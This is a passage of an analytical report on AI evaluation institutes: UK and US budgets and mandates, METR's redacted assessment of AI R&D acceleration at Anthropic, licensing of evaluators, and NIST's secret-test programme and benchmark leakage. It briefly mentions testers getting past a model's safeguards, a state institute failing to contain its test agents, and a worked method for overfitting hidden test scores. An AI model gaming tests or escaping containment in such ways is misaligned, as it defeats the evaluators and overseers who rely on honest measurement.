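ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the US centre's allocation as $10 million a year, or about one-eighth of the British budget. The Associated Press did not break down this figure, which may leave out staff or computing power that other parts of government lend. The figure of about $100 million comes from Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to put the centre on a legal footing. He said in FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the centre probably needs close to that much every year.

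If the American centre hired as many technical staff per dollar as the British one, $10 million would pay for about 13. They could do useful research on methods or test a model or two in depth, but they would be far too few to serve as the country's inspector of advanced AI. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Its request may be self-interested, since one respected federal tester might suit the company better than several state ones.

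### Whether state testing crowds out the nonprofits

The alternative to a large state body is a field of outside evaluators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists six private organisations that evaluate or red-team models: Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and VirtueAI. A state institute could leave such groups short of staff, access to models, donations or customers. There is some evidence about each of these risks, but the concern still rests mostly on argument.

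Competition for staff is the most plausible worry, because so few people can do this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with drawing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector, and they see growing competition from American nonprofits. They do not show that either side has lost people to the other. The best-documented competition for staff comes from AI developers. During METR's work at Anthropic this year, one member of its team negotiated with the company about a job and declined its offer.

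Nonprofits have recently been gaining access to AI companies. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents inside their own companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. These four leading developers would probably not have agreed to this if state institutes were using up their willingness to admit outsiders. They might have admitted METR sooner if no institute existed, but nothing suggests it.

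Donors might decide that the taxpayer now covers AI testing and give their money elsewhere. In the one clear case, however, private donors added money to the British government's contract for Inspect Evals.

Free testing by a state institute could hurt firms that charge for it, and can even reduce the total number of tests. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a firm spends £1.2 million a year on its team and sells eight tests at £180,000 each, for £1.44 million. If the institute offers two of the eight customers the same test for free, the firm's income drops to £1.08 million. It closes, the other six customers have no tester, and the number of tests falls from eight to two.

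A free government test can undercut a private one only if the two are close substitutes. A standard benchmark run might take customers from private firms, but a test built on classified knowledge of weapons would not, because those firms could never have offered it. The British institute promised at its founding not to compete with private evaluation companies, and the division of labour that Stein and colleagues propose would help it keep that promise. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, so a free government test could not have undercut it on price.

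Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that a cluster of think tanks and firms has grown up around the British institute, with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year in economic value. This is evidence that the institute has not severely crowded out other organizations. But the figures cover AI assurance in general, most of which doesn't involve testing the newest models, and nobody knows how large the cluster would be without the institute.

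Some benefits are better documented than these possible harms. Inspect spared Apollo and METR from having to maintain their own frameworks. The British institute also gave work to Faculty AI and Arcadia Impact, so the state buys from outside evaluators as well as competing with them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to buy more evaluations from domestic firms, though they advise the institute against becoming a research funder.

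The claim that state testing makes outside evaluation respectable, and so increases demand for it, is harder to check. Governments can raise demand. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But that was a political pledge, and it would have had the same effect even if the government had never tested a model.

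### What METR could see at Anthropic

In the same announcement, Anthropic gave METR what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that they have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

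METR published its first large result on 5 November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It assessed how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, which no outsider can determine from public models alone. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, and drew on some 15 staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The data also included metrics on several stages of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

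METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

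The result depends a good deal on method. Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Possible reasons are that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, or that its earlier figures were too low. The public evidence is therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

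Anthropic redacted from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative in narrowing its range, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

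This assessment gave Anthropic more power to redact than the terms it had just advertised. According to Сизов, the company said in October that it could not veto publication and could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. But in the November assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Future assessments will show whether Anthropic follows the narrower rule when the evidence is commercially valuable.

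An October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing from this light review, whereas it cut a great deal from a deep one. An evaluator with deeper access learns more, including more that it can't publish.

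Even so, the public learned of a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that nobody outside the company would have known about if an outsider had not read both. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

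A state institute without legal powers would be in much the same position as METR. A company might show it more, since it may trust a government with secrets that it would not let a nonprofit publish, but the institute would still need the company's permission. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence, which neither METR nor the institutes have the power to do.

### Who pays, and who is independent

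Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion fairly well. It used the free model access Anthropic supplied mostly to analyse the data.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. As evidence of closeness, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

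The objection about numbers can be checked against the worksheet. METR's assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or a little over six staff-months. Stein and colleagues' experts thought that a single round of expert red-teaming on one model might need at least ten staff-months. The tasks differ, since METR's was mostly analysis and interviews, but continuously supervising an industry would take far more work than one such assessment of one company.

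METR's record weakens the objection about closeness. In May 2026 METR wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report that it did not think "the report adequately supports its conclusion", and criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey. An evaluator that wanted only to please would not have published that. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR could not insist on it. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

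Nonprofits must also be able to keep what they see secure. In its August 2026 security update, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March, and in May had tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. The incidents are a reason to prefer public bodies where leaks would be most dangerous, though the British institute's trouble containing its own test agents shows that public bodies can have serious security failures too.

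Evaluators with access still need better methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is further evidence that better methods are needed. A government that never entered Anthropic's offices could still fund research on how to measure acceleration, and every evaluator with access could use the results.

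### Should evaluators need a licence?

If developers choose their own evaluators, they can choose lenient ones. Stein and colleagues write that an auditor has a reason to go easy on the company that selects it, so that it will be selected again. A licence limits the choice to evaluators that a public body has judged fit to do the work.

In the radio-device industry, private laboratories test the devices and the state checks the laboratories. Stein and colleagues estimate that the American government needs only about eight people for this, one of them in an accreditation programme at NIST. For advanced AI, they recommend accreditation of auditors' expertise, quality standards with consequences for failure, and security clearances for grey- and white-box work on highly capable models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a milder arrangement for Britain, in which the institute would help to set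 requirements for work on critical infrastructure and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that meet them.

Licensing of evaluators became a point of dispute in the US Congress in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported.

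One can reasonably argue for leaving evaluators unlicensed. The field is tiny, and the cost of qualifying would fall hardest on small nonprofits, while a firm the size of Accenture could easily afford it. Licensing also requires an agreed standard of competence, and as recently as 2024 the British institute judged the science too immature for certification. Licensing too early could entrench today's weak tests.

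That argument does not apply to licensing evaluators for independence. Rules about shares, payments, job offers and personal ties don't require advances in evaluation science, and accountants have long worked under such rules. METR disclosed a colleague's talks with Anthropic and had someone without the conflict review the colleague's work. It did so voluntarily, and a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet.

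## The 2025 changes of name and mandate in Britain and the United States

A government institute takes its agenda from ministers, whereas METR can decide for itself what to study. In 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, removed the word "safety" from the names of their countries' institutes. Kyle announced his change in February and Lutnick in June, and neither needed a vote in the legislature. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, while Lutnick presented his change as a break with the past. Their statements are a poor guide to what happened to evaluation science, especially in the United States, where the renamed centre published more about how to measure AI than its predecessor had.

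### What Britain added, dropped and kept

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the AI Security Institute would get a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as making child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the national security community, including the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

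Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. This was the clearest push towards running tests of anything he announced. The institute can do part of this work alone, because it can test open-weight models without asking the developer.

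The AI Security Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle left bias to other programmes in his department, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. In a statement to both houses, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* replied that the government had earlier promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute. Both could be right if the institute's remit had included bias but it had done little work on it.

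The British institute continued to consider dangers from AI models themselves after "safety" was dropped from its name. Citing the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle told Parliament that danger might come from the models as well as from people misusing them. The institute's research agenda, which techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates to 6 May, covered cyberattacks, human control of AI, disruption to society and the influence of AI on people's opinions, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. The institute's research areas extend beyond what "security" might suggest, and its own list includes how to make society more resilient as AI spreads through critical sectors.

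The agenda put growing emphasis on safeguards, on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) and on control (overseeing systems that might not). Much of this research aims to reduce the danger rather than measure it. The AI Security Institute now describes its work as conducting research and developing and testing mitigations. Anyone who defends "research" at the institute should therefore say which kind, because scientists who are designing safeguards have less time to improve tests. The two kinds overlap, since nobody can tell whether a safeguard works without a good way to measure it.

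The institute's publications fit Kyle's promise of continuity fairly well. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, still had the word "safety" on its cover. The institute also kept working on methods. Its 2026 studies of how computing limits change an agent's score are evaluation science, and so are its tools for reading long transcripts. The renaming changed the institute's topics and partners more than its balance between science and testing.

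In a less noticed item, the same press release announced that the government had signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services. Sovereign AI, a separate unit from the institute, was responsible for the agreement, but the government was now courting a company whose models the institute tested.

### What the American statement changed

Lutnick was much blunter, complaining in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. The renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would stay inside NIST and be industry's main contact with the government for AI testing and research.

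Lutnick gave the centre six duties. Three were mainly about testing: leading unclassified evaluations for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, comparing American and adversaries' systems, and looking for backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems. A fourth was to write guidelines for measuring and improving AI security, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. A fifth was to work with defence, energy and intelligence agencies on both evaluation methods and the evaluations themselves. The last was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

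| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New emphasis | Criminal misuse; models from any country | Foreign AI and international competition; backdoors; opposing foreign regulation |
| Government partners | Home Office, defence and cybersecurity bodies | Defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Left out | Bias and freedom of speech | Authenticating AI-generated content; test environments for researchers |
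| Kept | Tests for weapons and cyber risks; concern about the models themselves | Voluntary testing; guidelines; a home in NIST |

The American omissions got less attention than the British ones because Lutnick did not announce them. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) quotes the founding mandate of 2023, which included standards for authenticating AI-generated content and test environments for outside researchers. Neither is among the six duties. The test environments matter more here because they would have been a public good like Inspect.

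Lutnick also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This instruction could be read as a demand for better science, because demonstrating a risk requires a valid test. It could also discourage work on risks that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate, where new methods are most needed. Kyle had told Parliament that the full extent of the risk from the models themselves was unknown, and that this was a reason to study it.

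NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page for the centre under its second new name, lists almost the same duties as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The seventeen tasks in the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a long list of recommended actions for federal agencies. On its recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST counts 17 tasks for the centre in the plan but does not list them. The copy of the plan kept by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, names the centre in 17 actions (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), but one of these appears word for word under two headings, so there are 16 different tasks.

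| Kind of task | Actions that name the centre |
|---|---|
| Research (3, counting the repeat) | Build and maintain evaluations for national-security risks (printed twice); help with a defence research programme on interpretability, control and robustness |
| Testing (4) | Test leading models for national-security risks; test adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities and foreign influence; test Chinese models for censorship and party talking points; help to run a hackathon that probes AI systems |
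| Standards and guidance (4) | Guidelines for federal agencies that run their own evaluations; standards for high-security data centres; an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance; standards for responding to AI incidents |
| Coordination and staffing (6) | Meetings on building evaluations; intelligence on foreign AI projects; helping companies protect their technology; a network for sharing threat information; advising other agencies' security officers on incidents; recruiting leading researchers |

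Only three of the 16 tasks clearly push the centre towards evaluation science: building the national-security evaluations, writing guidelines for other agencies' evaluations, and holding meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers share what they have learned about building tests. The four testing tasks push it towards only running tests. The other nine do neither. One of these, the defence programme, is plainly research, but it is research into how models work inside and how to make them controllable and hard to attack.

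The White House put the centre in charge of only four tasks, of which three are tests and the fourth is the meetings. For most of the other tasks, the centre is one of several agencies listed.

The action in the plan that deals most directly with evaluation science does not name the centre. Under it, federal agencies are to support "the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", led by NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. As part of NIST, the centre could claim a share of this work, and it did. But it could have dropped its research on methods altogether and still carried out nearly every action that names it. Testbeds for trying out AI systems went to the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, so this part of the 2023 mandate partly survived outside the centre.

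The plan also only advises agencies to do these things and does not legally bind them, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, pointed out in 2026. IFP put the centre's budget at about $15 million a year, including a share of a loan from a government technology fund, and estimated that the tasks relevant to preparing for advanced AI would need up to $84 million. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million of that before computing and overheads, nearly twice the $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations.

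IFP expects the balance to shift over time from developing evaluations to running them, because a finished evaluation can be used for many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, since new tests so often become too easy for leading models. If evaluations go out of date faster than IFP expects, institutes will have to keep developing new ones, which is the more expensive half of the work.

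In its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year, the administration leaned towards testing. It asked Congress for $27 million, with an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. The expansion was for rapid testing of leading models, evaluations of Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad.

### What the US centre published before and after

On paper, then, the American centre had moved towards tests. Its publications moved the other way.

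Before the change, the institute's most visible products were two evaluations it conducted with its British counterpart. The November 2024 report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, cyber skills, software development and safeguards. Testers got past the safeguards with publicly known methods. The December report on OpenAI's o1 came out 13 days after the full model. The institute also drafted guidance on misuse, which NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes as best practices for developers who want to manage the risk that people will use their models to cause harm.

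After the change, the centre mostly published work on measurement methods. Between January and spring 2026 it issued the draft guidance NIST AI 800-2, the statistical report AI 800-3, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release. NIST's list of the centre's news for the months up to spring 2026 contains nothing like the two reports on American models. The evaluations of named models on the list are of systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

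The centre still had agreements to test American models. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The agreements cover research as well as tests before and after release. The number of companies grew, but most of the results were not made public, so a count of publications makes the centre look more like a research body than it was.

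The research was real, though. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST set out the open questions that the centre wanted to work on. They ask whether a test of maths problems measures mathematical reasoning, how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, when one AI model can reliably grade another, and how publishing a benchmark limits its later use. Most of these questions would be familiar to the British institute. To justify the programme, the researchers quote the Action Plan's line about the science of measuring AI and Lutnick's phrase "testing and collaborative research", neither of which is much of an instruction. The staff seem to have pursued science that their mandate barely required, which was easier inside an agency devoted to measurement.

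The draft of AI 800-2 is for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at third-party evaluators. It covers only automated benchmark tests, a limited tool that suits evaluators with little time or money. NIST asked the public which of the draft's recommendations were established and which were emerging, and took comments until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on how reliable AI agents are. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a group of civil-rights organisations praised the effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to expand it. The letter calls the US institute the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation", although Lutnick had removed "Safety" from its name.

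AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators say whether they are estimating accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on a wider universe of similar ones, choose an explicit statistical model of how the scores arise, and disclose its assumptions. It demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, which has long been used in other sciences. In a simple version, AI model *i* has log-odds $\theta_i-b_j$ of answering question *j* correctly, where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population. Every model's answers then help to estimate how hard each question is, and the margins of error on ability are often narrower than those from simple averages. The method needs more assumptions than averaging, but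 evaluators have some ways to check them.

The method can also show why a model got its score. NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question about simple tables, but some of these questions were much harder than others. Questions about logical fallacies varied less in difficulty, but the models answered them less consistently.

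An exaggerated case shows why a ministry should care. Suppose one model always solves the same 83 of 100 hacking challenges and always fails the other 17, while another has an 83% chance of solving each challenge. Both score 83% on average. With three independent attempts at each challenge, the first still solves 83, but the second solves each one with probability $1-0.17^3$, or about 99.5%. A persistent attacker would much prefer the second model, but the plain score doesn't show this difference.

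Lutnick's change did not stop the research, but the dates make it unclear how much the new mandate contributed to it. The testing experience behind AI 800-2 goes back to 2024. The centre listed the statistical report among its current projects in December 2025, but the ideas in it may be older.

### The network that put "science" in its name

The two institutes also belong to a ten-member international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

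In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
- Explain the methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Fit the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
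- Check quality even when resources are short, for instance by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately, including how the testers drew out the model's abilities.
- Write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them.
- Support claims with estimates of uncertainty and realistic test conditions.
- Consider how models and their safeguards perform in different languages and cultures.

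Hardly anyone would dispute these practices, but many evaluators still ignore them. Most benchmarks, for example, lack estimates of uncertainty. A separate list of open questions covers the harder matters. One is whether evaluations should use risk models, which are the starting point for the British institute's own testing. Others are how much evaluators should publish, what they should do first when money is short, how strictly to standardize reports, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

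The British and American governments described the same agreement differently. The British government talked about public trust, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) ties CAISI's participation to promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network, although the network was founded seven months before CAISI was given that name. Measurement was perhaps the one subject on which governments with such different aims could still cooperate, which may be why it is in the network's name.

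Five months later the members finished a guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It builds on the American draft AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators, who can use it without asking any government. It warns that automatic grading tempts testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score, and tells them to compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgements. But the guide deals mainly with existing tests of capability. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, attacking safeguards or measuring how much AI helps a person, and it refers readers elsewhere for most advice on testing agents. An evaluator worried about a dangerous new model would need guidance on several of these topics.

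The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers by three members of the network on the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as weapons data and ways of breaking safeguards. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test would inform and which results would change it, and then to begin with light tests. Singapore's wrote about testing complete systems in realistic surroundings. The network plans to address agents next.

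### Continuity, abandonment or a useful correction

Some of the warmest reactions in America came from people who wanted the government to keep testing AI and had feared a worse outcome. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carson wanted lawmakers to provide enough money and authority for that mission. Brookings had argued three months earlier that the name hardly mattered, and that "safety institute" was a misnomer anyway, because policymakers also want AI to be reliable, secure and fair.

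Paulo Carvao saw a real change of purpose. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) contrasts a vision of long-term risk reduction and public accountability with one of innovation, speed and global competition, and presents the renaming as a shift from the first to the second. The tests for cyber and weapons risks did continue, as Carson expected. But the record favours Carvao on public accountability, since NIST's list shows no successors to the reports on American models that the institute published in 2024.

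In Britain, the critic quoted by UKAuthority accepted that national security was an essential duty but feared that nobody would attend to the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the new partnership with the defence laboratory. It argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that advanced AI models have security weaknesses that make them dangerous in military and intelligence work. According to the government, the defence laboratory was there to help assess such risks, so the partnership could expose the weaknesses AI Now worried about, but it could also give the British institute a reason to keep quiet about them.

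Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, had taken a third position in early 2025, before Lutnick acted. The new administration had just suggested that agencies consider firing staff in their probation period, which would have removed virtually everyone at the American institute, but the threat passed. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the institute should survive, with more money and without regulatory powers. He disliked the Biden administration's idea of AI safety, which he thought mixed up catastrophe with bias and misinformation, but he knew of nothing the institute had published that pushed a progressive social agenda. Because Ball was a critic of that idea of safety, his view counts against Lutnick's complaint about censorship, at least as it applied to the institute's own work.

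Ball also proposed a larger role for the institute. In his example, a hospital's technology chief wants to buy an AI system to update health records. The state regulator tells her to do a good job and write a report about it, but neither knows how to measure a good job. Ball thought the institute could help by releasing free tools for building tests of agents, publishing guidelines for people who write tests, and perhaps paying for new tests in particular industries. Regulators could then write more specific rules, which the institute would not need to enforce. A reader from Australia replied that a narrowly focused institute would be more likely to succeed, and that existing regulators should pay for tests in most industries.

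Ball wanted less regulation, but the argument for a non-regulatory body is therefore also an argument for evaluation science. Some of what Ball proposed happened. The US centre wrote guidelines and signed an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI, which is close to the hospital's problem. The best-known free tools for testing agents came from Britain.

The supporters of the American body also agreed that Congress should give it a legal basis. Brookings wanted this in March 2025. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, did too a year later, arguing in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) that the centre's mission needed protection from political turnover. The House science committee had passed a bill to authorize a similar centre in 2024, and its staff noted in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) that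 the bill fitted both Lutnick's announcement and the plan's recommendations on evaluation. Research on methods takes years to produce results, so it is more vulnerable than a programme of quick tests when a single official can rewrite the mandate.

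## NIST's secret test data and the problem of teaching to the test

In July 2026 NIST's Information Technology Laboratory launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that grades AI models on data their developers do not have. The laboratory is separate from the renamed centre, so the programme does not depend on the duties that Lutnick gave the centre. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* cites a NIST bulletin of 27 July, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August as the start of the testing period.

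A common complaint about institutes that publish their tests is that developers will train their models to pass them. This is teaching to the test, which raises scores without improving the underlying ability. If the complaint holds in general, an institute has to choose between doing evaluation science in public and running tests that measure ability. NIST's AITE programme is a good place to check, because NIST publishes a good deal about the tests but keeps the questions secret.

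### How AITE works

Anyone who accepts NIST's rules can take part as a data provider or a model provider. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) presents itself as a neutral host for both. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

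Some of NIST's other evaluations are more open. NIST lets participants in a pilot test of AI-generated code download the data and upload their outputs, and it releases evaluation datasets for its media forensics challenge.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three subjects so far, all for models that can read images as well as text. The first is quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons and that experts still tune largely by trial and error. The second is checking genetic variants, and the third is spotting emergencies in video. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one unnamed model, "Example Model 1", submitted in May. In the table, lower scores are better, and the last column follows from NIST's scoring formulas.

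| Subject | What the model has to do | Items | Example model | A model that ignores the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Estimate the chances that an image shows no dot, one or two | 641 | 0.27 | 0.22 at most |
| Human genome | Say whether a list of variants matches an image of DNA data | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | Say whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

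NIST publishes a test plan for each subject that gives the type of input, the size of the dataset, the source of the right answers and the formula for the score. It also publishes a leaderboard with each model's name, score and margin of error. It keeps the images and the answers secret.

The programme is small. NIST will accept very few new tests and models in the first of four phases, though it hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. No test in the three subjects measures whether a model is dangerous, so AITE is more useful as an example of how to keep a test secret than as a safety test.

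### Framework, method and questions

A tester can publish the framework, the method or the questions, and they leak very different amounts.

A testing framework such as Inspect contains no questions or answers of its own, so a developer who studies it learns at most how to format a reply. But a full log from Inspect includes the test questions, so a tester who posts one to prove a result also makes those questions public.

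The method covers the kind of task the model gets, how the tester chose and labelled the material, and how the scoring works. A developer who reads NIST's plans could collect similar images and train on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from "benchleaking", where the test's own questions get into the training data. Whether benchmaxxing does harm depends on what the test is for. A laboratory that wants a model to read quantum-dot diagrams should be pleased if the developer trained it on thousands of them. But if the diagrams are supposed to stand for scientific reasoning in general, the score may rise without any improvement in that reasoning.

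Anyone who has the questions and answers has the test. Rewording them offers little protection. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments by Palavalli and colleagues in which training on masked or altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data of the same kind.

This can happen without developers cheating. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways benchmark material gets into training data: developers scrape the benchmark's own files from the web, scrape blog posts and teaching materials that work through the solutions, fine-tune on collections of similar questions, or include the questions on purpose. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks also spread so quickly across repositories and forums that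 developers have trouble keeping them out.

### What leaked questions do to a score

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can truly solve half of them. If 30% of the questions were in its training data, it answers those 60 from memory. It solves half of the other 140, which is 70, and scores 130 out of 200, or 65%. In general

$$s=c+(1-c)p$$

where *s* is the score, *c* the share of questions that leaked and *p* the model's true ability. This assumes that the leaked questions are no harder than the rest.

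The margin of error does not show that questions have leaked. With 200 questions it is about 7 points either way, so the tester would report a range of 58% to 72%, well above the true figure of 50%. With 2,000 questions and the same share leaked, the margin would shrink to about 2 points, but the score would be just as wrong. Someone who knew which questions had leaked could drop them and calculate 70 out of 140, but outsiders seldom know. Hiding the questions sets *c* to zero, at least at first.

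### How secrecy wears out

A developer learns a little about the hidden questions from each score the tester reports. In an extreme case, the test has 200 yes-or-no questions and the developer's programs can only guess. She submits 100 programs, each of which guesses at random but always gives the same answer to the same question. By luck, some score 53% and others 47%. She reverses the answers of every program that scored below half, so all 100 are now slightly better than chance on this test. Then she submits a final program that answers each question by majority vote of the 100.

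It will score about 71%. She has never seen a question, and on fresh questions the program would get 50%. With *k* trial submissions and *n* questions, the expected score is roughly

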